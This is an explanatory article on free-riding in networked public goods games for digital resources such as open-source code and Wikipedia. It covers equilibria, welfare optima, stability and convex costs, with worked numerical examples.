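# Free-riding and non-exclusivity in networked digital public goods games

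## Shared digital resources and the incentive to free-ride

A digital public good is a digital resource, such as an open-source code library, an online encyclopedia article or a public dataset, that anyone can use without depleting it. The people who produce it spend time or money, while everyone benefits. Economists and computer scientists study the temptation to leave the work to others using public goods games, which are mathematical models in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared resource. Networked versions account for people benefiting more from some contributors than from others.

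### Non-exclusivity and non-rivalry

Non-exclusivity, which economists usually call non-excludability, means that nobody can keep others from using a resource once it exists. Non-rivalry means that one person's use does not reduce what remains for others. Examples of such resources in Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, include software on the code-hosting site GitHub, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and MNIST, a popular public machine-learning database. A programmer who downloads an open-source library leaves the original intact, and the licence lets her use her copy even if she has never fixed a bug in the library.

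A film on a streaming service is just as easy to copy, but the service shows it only to subscribers. Fish in the open sea have the opposite combination: hardly anyone can stop a boat from going out, and each catch leaves fewer fish. Economists usually set out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, which Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, fill with examples much like these:

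| | Use reduces what remains | Use leaves the resource intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner can exclude people** | Private good: a smartphone | Club good: a streaming subscription |
| **Nobody can exclude people** | Common-pool resource: a fish stock | Public good: an encyclopedia article |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases that call for restraint from cases that call for a contribution of resources. A fishery calls for restraint because people take too many fish. Digital public goods belong mainly to the second group. With a code library, for example, the problem is that people write too little code.

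Both properties come in degrees, and for digital resources non-exclusivity is largely a choice. A 2013 column on the economics blog Digitopoly contrasts the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, whose pictures of the stars anyone can open, with the archives of journal publishers, who charge for files that are just as non-rival. The economist James Buchanan explains in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter in the online library Econlib, that a pure public good can serve additional consumers at zero marginal cost, meaning no extra cost per person, so excluding anyone is inefficient. A paywall raises money for the producers, but it also turns away readers who would have benefited.

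The content of a digital resource is non-rival, but the work and machinery that keep it usable are rival. At busy times, requests for the same web page compete for server capacity. A maintainer (someone who reviews and repairs a project's code) cannot spend the same hour on two users' bug reports, and AI-written contributions, which are easy to send but slow to review, take up the same limited time. An open licence does not increase the supply of these inputs. In a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed AI system can remain out of reach for most people because they lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to run it.

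The term also has a narrower official use. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body founded in 2019, checks resources against nine indicators, including an open licence, relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and safeguards against harm. Its registry had 241 entries at the start of 2026. The economic definition has no such requirements, so even a freely available program for sending spam would meet it.

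### The contribution game

Free-riding means using a shared resource while contributing nothing, or less than one would if others did not contribute. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds the first clear statement in English of why this causes trouble in a long footnote that the economist Richard Musgrave published in 1939. Musgrave imagined a public service with many contributors. A contributor who pays less hardly changes the total, so she keeps the money, still enjoys the service and provokes no reprisals. If all of them reason this way, the service shrinks. Some of Musgrave's contemporaries regarded such behaviour as pathological, and he assumed only for the sake of argument that everyone would behave this way. In his dissertation two years earlier, he had written that assuming purely egoistic motives was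 as unrealistic as assuming purely altruistic ones.

A contribution game puts this reasoning into a form that one can calculate with. There are n players. Player i chooses an effort xᵢ, the amount she contributes, and receives a gain kᵢ, the amount of useful work that reaches her, her own included. In the simplest case everyone benefits equally from everyone's work, and each player's gain is just the total effort, k = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, her payoff is her benefit minus her cost:

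uᵢ = fᵢ(kᵢ) − cᵢ(xᵢ)

The benefit f rises with the gain but typically flattens out, because the hundredth worked example in a manual helps less than the first. The cost c depends only on the player's own effort. It may rise in proportion to effort, or it may be convex, meaning that each further unit of effort adds more cost than the last. For example, a Wikipedia editor can add basic facts quickly, but checking accuracy and adding depth requires more and more specialist knowledge.

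A player's best response is the effort that gives her the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts in which every player's effort is a best response to the others' efforts. The welfare optimum is the set of efforts that maximises the sum of all players' payoffs. Under-provision means that the total contribution is lower than it would be at the welfare optimum.

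To see why equilibrium and optimum come apart, consider one more small unit of effort. Its marginal benefit to a player, written f′, is the extra benefit she gets from it, and its marginal cost, c′, is the extra cost to whoever supplies it. A player who thinks only of her own payoff goes on contributing until her own marginal benefit has fallen to her marginal cost:

fᵢ′(k) = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

But the unit she adds benefits the other players too. At the welfare optimum, their marginal benefits belong in the comparison:

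f₁′(k) + f₂′(k) + … + fₙ′(k) = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

Under the condition that the economist Paul Samuelson derived in 1954, a public good is provided efficiently when the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. In his more general version, a person's marginal benefit is the amount of some private good that she would give up for one more unit of the public good, and the marginal cost is the amount of the private good that society must give up to produce that unit. If ten readers would each pay €3 for another chapter of a software manual that costs €20 to write, they value it at €30 in total, so it is worth writing, yet no single reader would pay for it. The amounts people would pay are added together because everyone uses the same unit of a public good, whereas for a private good such as ice cream one adds up the quantities that buyers want at a given price.

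The condition describes an efficient outcome but not how to reach it. In a market, people normally reveal what they would pay by bidding. Desmarais-Tremblay quotes Musgrave's 1957 observation that this fails for public goods, because people who know they cannot be excluded have no need to reveal their preferences. Each of the ten readers can keep quiet about their €3 and hope that the other nine reveal theirs.

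### A worked example

In a game with n identical players, each player gets a benefit of 2√k from total effort k and loses 1 per unit of her own effort xᵢ, so her payoff is 2√k − xᵢ. Her marginal benefit from effort is the derivative of 2√k, or 1/√k. When total effort is 0.25, her marginal benefit is 2, which is more than the 1 she loses per unit, so she adds effort. When total effort is 4, her marginal benefit is only 0.5, so she cuts back if any of the effort is hers. Marginal benefit equals marginal loss when 1/√k = 1, so k = 1.

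A player's best response is therefore to contribute 1 minus whatever the others supply, or nothing if they already supply 1 or more. Efforts are strategic substitutes, which means that when one player does more, another wants to do less. In equilibrium, total effort is exactly 1 for any n. If it were lower, any player would gain by adding to it, and if it were higher, any contributor would gain by doing less. Adding an eleventh player to a group of ten therefore adds a user but leaves total effort unchanged.

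The calculation determines the total contribution but not who supplies it. Ten players may contribute 0.1 each, for a payoff of 1.9 each. By the definition above, all ten are free-riding, since any of them would contribute a full unit if she were alone. Alternatively, one player may supply the whole unit and receive a payoff of 1, while the other nine contribute nothing and receive 2 each. Economists call the second outcome a specialised equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which some players contribute the full amount and all others contribute nothing.

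The best total effort k maximizes the sum of all n players' payoffs. Every player receives the benefit of 2√k, but each unit of effort lowers only its supplier's payoff, by 1, so the sum is 2n√k − k. Its derivative, n/√k − 1, is zero at k = n². For ten players the best total is 100 units, but they supply only 1.

| Players | Total effort in equilibrium | Total effort at the optimum | Sum of payoffs in equilibrium | Sum of payoffs at the optimum |
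|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 19 | 100 |

Samuelson's condition confirms the result. At a total of 100, each of the ten players has a marginal benefit of 0.1, so their marginal benefits add up to 1, the cost of a unit. In equilibrium they add up to 10, while a unit still costs 1. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derive the same kind of mismatch for two households that both contribute. The households' valuations of another unit add up to 2, but Samuelson's rule requires 1.

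A promise to contribute would not keep the group at the optimum. Suppose all ten players have agreed to contribute 10 each, which gives every player a benefit of 20 and a payoff of 10. If one player stops contributing, the total falls to 90 and her benefit falls to about 19. She keeps her contribution of 10 and loses only about 1 in benefit, and the other nine have the same incentive to stop.

The gap is hundredfold because the benefit function is a square root. If the benefit were the natural logarithm of k, the equilibrium total would still be 1 but the optimum would be n, so ten players would contribute a tenth of the optimal total.

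### Why the game needs a network

In the example, every unit of effort benefits all players equally, which is seldom true of digital resources. Cheng and colleagues point to a specialised dictionary on Wikipedia, which benefits people in the relevant field more than others. A fix to a code library matters most to people whose programs use it. Some effects are even negative. For example, a diligent peer reviewer improves a conference as a whole but may harm the author of a weak submission.

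The influence matrix W records these differences. It is a table whose entry in row i, column j, written wᵢⱼ, is the amount that player i gains from one unit of player j's effort. Imagine that Ana maintains a library for reading map files, Ben builds a route planner on top of it, and Chloe uses both to produce a hiking guide:

| | One unit from Ana | One unit from Ben | One unit from Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
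| **Ana's gain** | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Ben's gain** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| **Chloe's gain** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The entries on the diagonal are 1 because each player's own effort counts in full for her. An entry of 0 means that there is no link. The table need not be symmetric, and here it is not, since Chloe depends on Ana's work and Ana has no use for Chloe's. A player's gain is the sum of all efforts, each multiplied by the entry in her row:

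kᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

or k = Wx for all players at once. If Ana contributes 1, Ben 0.5 and Chloe nothing, Ana's gain is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, Ben's is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and Chloe's is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The weights change how much each player wants to contribute. With the payoffs from the worked example, each player wants a gain of 1. If Ana contributes 1 and Chloe contributes nothing, Ben already gains 0.8 from Ana's work, so his best response is to contribute 0.2. If Ana's work were a perfect substitute for his own, he would contribute nothing.

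The weights also change what the group should want. Reading down Ana's column, one unit of her effort produces gains of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, or 2.3 in all, whereas a unit from Chloe produces a gain of 1, all of it her own. Ana, deciding for herself, takes account only of the 1 on the diagonal. The networked form of Samuelson's condition weights each player's marginal benefit by the entry in the contributor's column:

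w₁ᵢf₁′(k₁) + w₂ᵢf₂′(k₂) + … + wₙᵢfₙ′(kₙ) = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

When every entry of W is 1, this reduces to the ordinary condition. The harm from under-provision on a network therefore depends partly on whose effort is missing. The group loses more when someone on whom many others depend contributes an hour less than when someone at the edge does. Which players free-ride depends on the pattern of links and on how the players' benefits and costs differ.

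### What theory, experiment and observation can show

The derivations above follow from the assumed payoffs, so data can only test whether real people, such as the editors of an encyclopedia, have those payoffs. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if private charity is a pure public good, the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. Andreoni judged this so far from the basic facts about charity that a realistic model would have to include other, non-altruistic motives for giving. Such models are most useful for tracing an outcome to its assumptions, so that when a prediction fails, researchers know which assumptions to re-examine.

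In an experiment, the researcher chooses the payoff function and pays participants accordingly. She therefore knows the equilibrium and the optimum, which nobody knows for a real code library, and can see where contributions fall between them. She can also assign people to network positions at random, which separates the effect of the links from the character of the people who would have formed them. For instance, web-based experiments by Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts suggest that cooperative behaviour spreads only to a player's direct neighbours. But participants face the researcher's incentives, often for small sums and a short time, and have little occasion to develop the pride or habit that might keep a volunteer working on the same project for years.

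Platform records show how much each real contributor did over long periods, but not what the work was worth to each user, so they cannot by themselves establish how far provision falls short of the optimum. The column on Digitopoly calls it obvious in retrospect that the gains to society from the technical standards behind the internet far exceeded the costs to government, but concedes that even there nobody has worked out the precise figures. The number of contributors doesn't measure the shortfall either, because if one user in a hundred writes all the articles in an online encyclopedia, it may still be badly under-provided, or that user may be the person who can write them with the least effort.

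## Theory: identical players on a fixed network

In the simplest networked contribution game, players differ only in their links. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) sets out such a game, and much of the later theory starts from it. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) tests the model in the laboratory and traces it to evidence that farmers experimented less with a new technology when their neighbours experimented more. Farmers can learn from a neighbour's field, much as programmers can copy a colleague's fix.

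### The target level

Every player has the same benefit function f and pays the same constant cost c for each unit of effort. Two players either have a link or do not, and links run both ways. A player benefits from her own effort and from her direct neighbours' efforts, all at full value, but gains nothing from work done two links away. Every entry of the influence matrix is therefore 0 or 1. Player i's payoff is

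uᵢ = f(kᵢ) − cxᵢ

where her gain kᵢ is her own effort plus the efforts of her neighbours.

The gain at which a player's marginal benefit equals the unit cost is her target, k*:

f′(k*) = c

As in the earlier game, her best response is to make up any shortfall between the others' total effort and the target, but here only her neighbours' efforts count. With a benefit of 2√k and a unit cost of 1, as in the earlier worked example, the target is 1. If the cost were convex, the target would also depend on how much of the work she did herself.

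In a Nash equilibrium, every contributor has a gain of exactly k*, and the neighbours of every non-contributor together supply at least k*. If all players are linked to each other, this is the earlier game, in which total effort is 1 and any division of it is an equilibrium. On a sparser network, each player has to reach the target in her own neighbourhood, so total effort depends on which players contribute.

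### Who contributes in equilibrium

In a specialised equilibrium, each player contributes the full target or nothing. The game can also have distributed equilibria, in which everyone contributes something, and hybrid equilibria, which fit neither description. Four players in a circle have a distributed equilibrium in which each contributes 1/3, since each player's contribution and her two neighbours' add up to the target of 1. They also have specialised equilibria in which two opposite players contribute 1 each and the other two contribute nothing. On a line of four, contributions of 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 1 form a hybrid equilibrium.

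Bramoullé and Kranton found that specialised equilibria correspond exactly to maximal independent sets, a concept from graph theory. An independent set is a group of players in which no two are neighbours. It is maximal if every player outside the group has a neighbour in it.

The contributors in a specialised equilibrium form a maximal independent set. If two of them were neighbours, each would already get the full target from the other and would do better to stop contributing. No two contributors can therefore be neighbours, so the set is independent. If a free-rider had no contributing neighbour, her gain would be zero and she would start to contribute. Every free-rider must therefore have at least one contributing neighbour, which makes the set maximal.

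Conversely, any maximal independent set gives an equilibrium in which its members contribute k* each and everyone else contributes nothing. Members get nothing from their neighbours, so k* is their best response. Outsiders get at least k* from neighbours in the set, so their best response is to contribute nothing.

Every network has at least one maximal independent set, so a specialised equilibrium always exists. We can find such a set by picking any player, crossing out her neighbours, picking another player from those who remain, and continuing until nobody is left. Starting from a different player may give a different set, and the sets may differ greatly in size.

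The same sets appear when effort is all-or-nothing by nature, as when somebody either fixes a bug or leaves it alone. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, place this "best-shot" game in the same framework. One contributor in the neighbourhood is enough, and a player acts only if none of her neighbours does.

The existence argument depends on links that run both ways, but dependence between software projects often runs one way. Suppose Ana uses Ben's library, Ben uses Chloe's and Chloe uses Ana's. If Ana contributes the full amount, Chloe stops contributing. Ben then has to contribute the full amount himself, which gives Ana a reason to stop too. This network therefore has no specialised equilibrium, and in its only equilibrium each developer contributes half the target. However, *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) proves that large random networks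 with one-way links almost surely have a specialised equilibrium. Making more links mutual never destroys an existing specialised equilibrium.

### A star with three leaves

In a four-player star, one player at the centre is linked to three others, the leaves, who are not linked to each other. The benefit is again 2√k and the unit cost is 1.

There are only two equilibria. Either the centre contributes a full unit and the leaves nothing, or each leaf contributes a unit and the centre nothing. If the centre contributed x between 0 and 1, each leaf would contribute the remaining 1 − x. The centre's gain would then be x + 3(1 − x), or 3 − 2x, which is more than 1 for any x below 1, so the centre would cut back.

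| Efforts | Total effort | Centre's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, leaves 0 (equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Centre 0, leaves 1 each (equilibrium) | 3 | 3.46 | 1 | 6.46 |
| Centre 16, leaves 0 (optimum) | 16 | −8 | 8 | 16 |

A unit from the centre reaches all four players. Samuelson's condition therefore requires 4/√k = 1, so the centre should contribute 16. Each player's marginal benefit is then 1/4. A unit from a leaf would reach only that leaf and the centre, so its combined benefit would be 1/2, which is less than its cost.

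The leaves' equilibrium uses three times as much effort as the centre's but yields lower welfare (the sum of all payoffs), because the leaves duplicate work that the centre could do once for everybody. The optimum gives the centre a payoff of −8, so a central player who cares only about her own payoff would not volunteer for it.

### Which equilibria last

An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. To test this, researchers usually change everyone's effort slightly and then let all players repeatedly choose their best responses to the latest efforts.

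Suppose the centre is the only contributor and drops from 1 to 0.99. In the next round, each leaf contributes 0.01, while the centre, who saw no contributions from the leaves, returns to 1. The centre then responds to the leaves' total of 0.03 by cutting back to 0.97, while the leaves, who saw the centre at 1, drop to zero. One round later, the leaves respond to 0.97 by contributing 0.03 each, and in the round after that the centre falls to 0.91. The centre's shortfall triples every two rounds. If players instead adjust gradually, the disturbance grows until only the leaves contribute.

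The equilibrium in which only the leaves contribute survives the same small change. If the leaves drop to 0.99 and the centre starts contributing 0.01, the centre still receives 2.97 from the leaves, nearly three times what she wants. She therefore stops contributing at once, and the leaves return to 1 a round later.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel restate the general rule from the 2007 paper that an equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours. A free-rider with only one contributing neighbour is on the verge of contributing. If that neighbour contributes slightly less, she makes up the difference, and the neighbour then has no reason to return to the original contribution. With two contributing neighbours, she receives twice her target and does not react to a small reduction. In the star, the centre has three contributing neighbours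 when the leaves contribute, but each leaf has only one when the centre contributes. In this example, stability therefore selects the equilibrium with lower welfare, in which the best-connected player free-rides.

By this test, some networks have no stable equilibrium. Among the six connected networks of four players, these are the line, the complete network and the triangle with a fourth player attached to one corner. The circle, the star and the square with one diagonal each have at least one stable equilibrium.

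Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, argue that the test is too narrow because it is applied to one equilibrium at a time, although equilibria often form continuous ranges. For two linked players, any division of one unit of effort is an equilibrium. If both contribute 0.5 and one moves to 0.6, gradual adjustment leads to 0.55 and 0.45. Their total effort is 1 again, but the equal division is unstable under the old test because the players have not returned to it. Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether play returns to any equilibrium in the range.

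Under this definition, every network has a stable equilibrium or range of equilibria, because any range that contains a largest independent set, meaning one with as many members as the network allows, attracts play from nearby. In the triangle with an attached player, the range in which the attached player contributes 1, the corner she touches contributes nothing, and the other two share a unit in any proportion is stable. The equilibrium in which the corner player is the only contributor is not. For an equilibrium with no others close by, such as either equilibrium of the star, the revised test gives the same answer as the original.

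Ranges are also typical. Bervoets and Faure checked every distinct connected network of four to ten players against a condition that guarantees a range. At least 4 of the 6 four-player networks have one, as do at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million ten-player networks. For most networks, then, the model can at best predict the total work neighbouring contributors do, not how they divide it.

### Ranking equilibria, and the cost of a new link

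No equilibrium in this model is efficient unless the network has no links, because contributors ignore the value of their effort to their neighbours. Some equilibria are still better than others. The lecture slides *Play on networks 1* (2005) distinguish the two factors that matter: how much effort the equilibrium uses and how far free-riders end up above the target.

In the circle of four, the distributed equilibrium uses only 4/3 units of effort but leaves everyone exactly at the target, so welfare is about 6.67. The specialised equilibrium uses 2 units, but each free-rider gets a gain of 2 from her two contributing neighbours, so welfare is about 7.66. If the benefit function went flat at the target, the extra gain would be worthless and the distributed equilibrium would have higher welfare, at 6.67 against 6.

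Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, generalise this comparison. They use a measure of how much additional work is worth to someone who has already reached the target:

σ = [f(nk*) − f(k*)] / [ck*(n − 1)]

The numerator is the extra benefit from having n times the target instead of just the target, and the denominator is the cost of the extra effort. The measure lies between 0 and 1. For the star with a benefit of 2√k, it is (4 − 2)/3, or 2/3.

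When σ is close to 1, free-riders value extra work at almost its full cost. Welfare is then highest, or nearly so, in the specialised equilibrium whose contributors have the most neighbours in total. When σ is close to 0, extra work is almost worthless to free-riders, and the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is best. In a network without loops, that is the specialised equilibrium with the fewest contributors. In a network with loops, such as the circle, it may not be specialised.

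For the star, the two equilibria tie at a welfare of 7 in the limit where σ reaches 1, because the centre has three neighbours and the three leaves have one each. As σ falls to 0, the centre's equilibrium stays at 7 while the leaves' drops to 5. The centre's equilibrium is therefore better whenever the benefit function flattens at all, but it is also unstable, so ranking the equilibria by welfare does not predict which one a group will settle into.

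The model also implies that more access can make a group worse off. With efforts held fixed, a new link can only help, since it gives two players access to each other's work. But it can also lead one of them to stop working. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that welfare can be higher when a network has "holes". After a link is added, the existing efforts remain an equilibrium if either of the linked players is a free-rider, but not if both contribute.

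Suppose there are two separate stars with four leaves each. In the best equilibrium, each centre contributes 1 and serves her four leaves, so each star has welfare of 5 × 2 − 1 = 9, and the total is 18. If the two centres are then linked, they cannot both contribute 1 in equilibrium, since each would free-ride on the other. In the best new equilibrium, one centre keeps contributing and the other stops, so the four leaves who relied on the centre who stopped must contribute 1 each. Total effort rises from 2 to 5, which reduces welfare by 3. Only the centre who stopped receives a larger benefit, an increase of 2√5 − 2, or about 2.47, so total welfare falls to about 17.47.

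The loss is small and depends on the shape of the network. With three leaves per star instead of four, the extra cost and the extra benefit are both 2, so welfare stays at 14. The comparison also uses the best equilibrium before and after the link is added, and neither is stable. In the stable equilibrium, the leaves contribute in both stars, so the link joins two free-riders and has no effect.

### When nobody can do the whole job

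A specialised equilibrium requires contributors who can supply the entire target alone. A volunteer maintainer with one free evening a week may not be able to. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) caps each player's effort at 1 and lets the target exceed this cap.

In the counterpart of a specialised equilibrium, everybody now contributes either 1 or nothing. If the target k* is a whole number, each contributor may have at most k* − 1 contributing neighbours, because with more she would cut back, and each free-rider must have at least k*. Every network has a set of contributors that meets these conditions. When k* is 1, these sets are again the maximal independent sets.

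Once the target reaches 2, the cap eliminates the four-player star's equilibrium in which only the centre contributes. Her single unit is not enough for the leaves, so they contribute too. For targets of 2 and 3, she then gets enough from them to stop, and only the leaves contribute. For a target of 4 or more, no player's neighbours can supply enough for her to free-ride, so everyone contributes the maximum.

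If the target is not a whole number, an all-or-nothing equilibrium may not exist. Take a complete network of four players with a target of 2.5. If two contribute fully, the other two each want another half unit, and if three do, each of them would rather contribute only half, so any equilibrium must include a fractional contribution. When an all-or-nothing equilibrium does exist for a target that is not a whole number, it is stable. Full contributors are clearly short of the target and free-riders are clearly above it, so a small disturbance doesn't change anyone's decision.

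### When neighbours' work is only a partial substitute

The model so far treats a neighbour's effort as a perfect replacement for one's own, but a library that somebody else wrote for a slightly different purpose is usually an imperfect one. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, let each unit of a neighbour's effort count as δ units of one's own, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With a target of 1, a player's best response is 1 − δ × (the neighbours' total effort), or zero if that is negative.

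When contributions are only partial substitutes, the equilibrium is often unique. Two linked players can divide a unit in any way when δ = 1, but for every δ below 1 they have a single equilibrium, in which each contributes 1/(1 + δ). Bramoullé and colleagues give a general condition for uniqueness that depends on one number calculated from the network.

Write the network as a table G with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, including on the diagonal. Now change everyone's effort slightly, by an amount εᵢ for player i. As long as nobody hits zero, each player responds by changing her own effort by −δ times the sum of her neighbours' changes. For certain patterns of change, adding up the neighbours' changes gives back the same pattern multiplied by a constant:

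Gε = λε

Such a constant λ is an eigenvalue of the network. The players' responses then reproduce the pattern, multiplied by −δλ. If λ is negative, they reinforce the original changes: some players do more, their neighbours do less, and this leads the first players to do more still. The lowest eigenvalue, λmin, gives the pattern that reinforces itself most strongly. If δ|λmin| is below 1, even this pattern shrinks with each round. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is then unique:

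|λmin| < 1/δ

Their proof uses a single function P of all the efforts, called a potential, which each player's best response maximises given what the others do:

P = sum of all xᵢ − ½ × sum of all xᵢ² − δ × sum of xᵢxⱼ over all links

The players therefore behave as if they were all maximizing the same function. The condition on λmin guarantees that this function has only one maximum and that there is no other point where the players would stop adjusting their choices.

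For the star with three leaves, let the centre change her effort by a and each leaf by b. The centre's neighbours change by 3b in total, and each leaf's only neighbour changes by a, so an eigenvalue must satisfy

3b = λa and a = λb

Substituting the second equation into the first gives λ² = 3, or λ = ±√3. The remaining eigenvalues are 0, so the lowest is −√3, about −1.73, and the condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ below 1/√3, about 0.58. The same √3 appeared in the earlier example with perfect substitutes, where the centre's shortfall tripled every two rounds and so grew by a factor of √3 per round.

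The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The star has a unique equilibrium for every δ below 1. When δ is below 1/3, all four players contribute, and the centre contributes least. At δ = 0.2, for example, the centre contributes about 0.45 and each leaf about 0.91. When δ is at least 1/3 but below 1, the centre contributes nothing and each leaf contributes 1. The equilibrium in which the centre alone contributes exists only when substitution is perfect, which is another reason to doubt that a group would settle there.

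For networks in which all players have equally many neighbours, the condition is exact. Here the arrangement of links can matter even when their number does not:

| Network | Lowest eigenvalue | Guaranteed unique for δ below |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | −1 | 1 |
| Line of four | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Star with three leaves | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Two triangles with matching corners linked | −2 | 0.50 |
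| Two groups of three, with all links between the groups | −3 | 0.33 |

The last two networks both have six players, nine links and three neighbours per player. At δ = 0.4, the linked triangles have only one equilibrium, in which each player contributes about 0.45. The two-group network has this equilibrium and two others, in which each player in one group contributes 1 and the other group free-rides. When a player in the triangles contributes more, two of the neighbours who respond are linked to each other, so they share the reduction. In the two-group network, the three neighbours are not linked to each other, so each responds in full, and their cuts lead the player's own group to contribute more. More generally, the lowest eigenvalue tends to be further below zero when a network divides into two sides with many links between them and few within.

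Above the threshold, every stable equilibrium has at least one free-rider. To test whether an equilibrium is stable, Bramoullé and colleagues apply the same condition only to the links among its contributors, provided that no free-rider is on the verge of contributing. In the two-group network at δ = 0.4, the equilibrium in which everyone contributes is unstable, but the one in which only one group contributes is stable because its contributors have no links among themselves to amplify a disturbance. Bramoullé and colleagues apply the result to firms that can learn from each other's research. When links are mostly local, clusters can form in which every firm does some research, but when firms also have distant links, a small number of them do the research in every stable equilibrium.

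In *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) find the same stability threshold when players revise their efforts one at a time in random order, which is closer to how volunteers on a platform act than simultaneous revision. They also show that when neighbours' work is a close substitute (δ above about 0.62), the contributors in a stable equilibrium form separate groups, with links between all members of a group and none between groups. The maximal independent sets of the original model are the case in which every group has a single member.

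## Theory: unequal players with rising costs

Contributors to a real project differ in skill as well as in their links. A professional developer may fix in ten minutes a bug that would take a hobbyist an evening, and even the professional slows down late in the day. Cheng and colleagues model both facts in the network game by giving each player her own benefit function and convex cost function.

### The model

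Player i's payoff is still fᵢ(kᵢ) − cᵢ(xᵢ), and her gain kᵢ depends on her row of the influence matrix W. Her benefit function is concave, so each further unit of gain adds no more benefit than the one before. Her cost function is convex, with a constant unit cost as the limiting case. Her effort lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. The off-diagonal entries of W can be any numbers, so links may run one way, differ in strength or be harmful.

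When costs rise with effort, players no longer have the fixed target gain of the constant-cost model. If a player's neighbours do little, she has to work at a level where extra effort costs her more, so she settles for a lower gain. She contributes until her marginal benefit equals her marginal cost, unless she reaches her maximum first. She contributes nothing if even her first bit of effort would cost more than it is worth to her.

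### Two players who share all effort

Suppose two players benefit equally from all work, so that k = x₁ + x₂. Each player's benefit is 10k − k² up to k = 5, where the marginal benefit, 10 − 2k, reaches zero. Beyond that point, the benefit stays at 25.

Suppose first that the two players have constant unit costs of 2 and 8. The low-cost player wants a total of 4, where her marginal benefit has fallen to her unit cost of 2. The high-cost player wants a total of only 1, so in equilibrium the low-cost player contributes 4 and the high-cost player contributes nothing.

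Now let the costs be x₁² and 4x₂², so that the marginal costs are 2x₁ and 8x₂. In equilibrium both equal the same marginal benefit:

10 − 2k = 2x₁ = 8x₂

The first player exerts four times as much effort as the second, so k = 5x₂. Substituting gives 10 − 10x₂ = 8x₂, so x₂ is about 0.56 and x₁ about 2.22. At the welfare optimum, both players' marginal benefits count, so the left-hand side doubles to 20 − 4k, and x₂ rises to about 0.71 and x₁ to about 2.86.

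| | First player | Second player | Total effort | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant costs, equilibrium** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| **Constant costs, optimum** | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| **Rising costs, equilibrium** | 2.22 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 33.95 |
| **Rising costs, optimum** | 2.86 | 0.71 | 3.57 | 35.71 |

With constant costs, the group loses because the first player contributes 4 instead of the optimal 4.5. The second player's idleness adds no loss, since she contributes nothing at the optimum either. With rising costs, both players contribute, but too little. Each still free-rides in part, contributing less than they would alone, which is 2.5 for the first player and 1 for the second.

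Complete free-riding ends here because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. Rising marginal costs alone would not end it. If the second player's cost were 8x₂ + x₂², her first bit of effort would cost 8 per unit, but the first player's 2.5 units would already have lowered the marginal benefit to 5, so she would again contribute nothing. The results below also do not cover start-up costs, because they assume convex costs. A newcomer to a code library, for example, has to learn how it works before her first fix, and further fixes then come more easily, whereas under a convex cost they would become harder.

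Rising marginal costs can make total effort grow with the group. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 2√k and a unit cost of 1, total effort k stayed at 1 for any number of players. If the cost is x²/2 instead, the marginal cost is x, which matches the old unit cost at a contribution of 1. When n identical players each contribute k/n, the equilibrium condition is 1/√k = k/n, so k = n^(2/3). At the optimum, n/√k = k/n, so k = n^(4/3).

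| Players | Equilibrium, constant cost | Optimum, constant cost | Equilibrium, rising cost | Optimum, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 2.92 | 8.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 4.64 | 21.5 |

Each newcomer now adds to the total, because the others can drop their most expensive work but have no reason to stop altogether. Ten players reach about a fifth of the optimal effort instead of a hundredth, and about 60% of the attainable total payoff instead of 19%. Rising costs narrow the gap partly because they lower the optimum.

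### Who carries the burden

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a small group with a common interest, the member with the largest stake tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which he described as the small exploiting the great. Constant costs produce an extreme version of this. In the two-player example, the player with the lower cost does all the work and ends up with a payoff of 16, while the other does nothing and gets 24. With rising costs the payoffs are about 15.1 and 18.8, so the lower-cost player is still worse off than the other, but by less.

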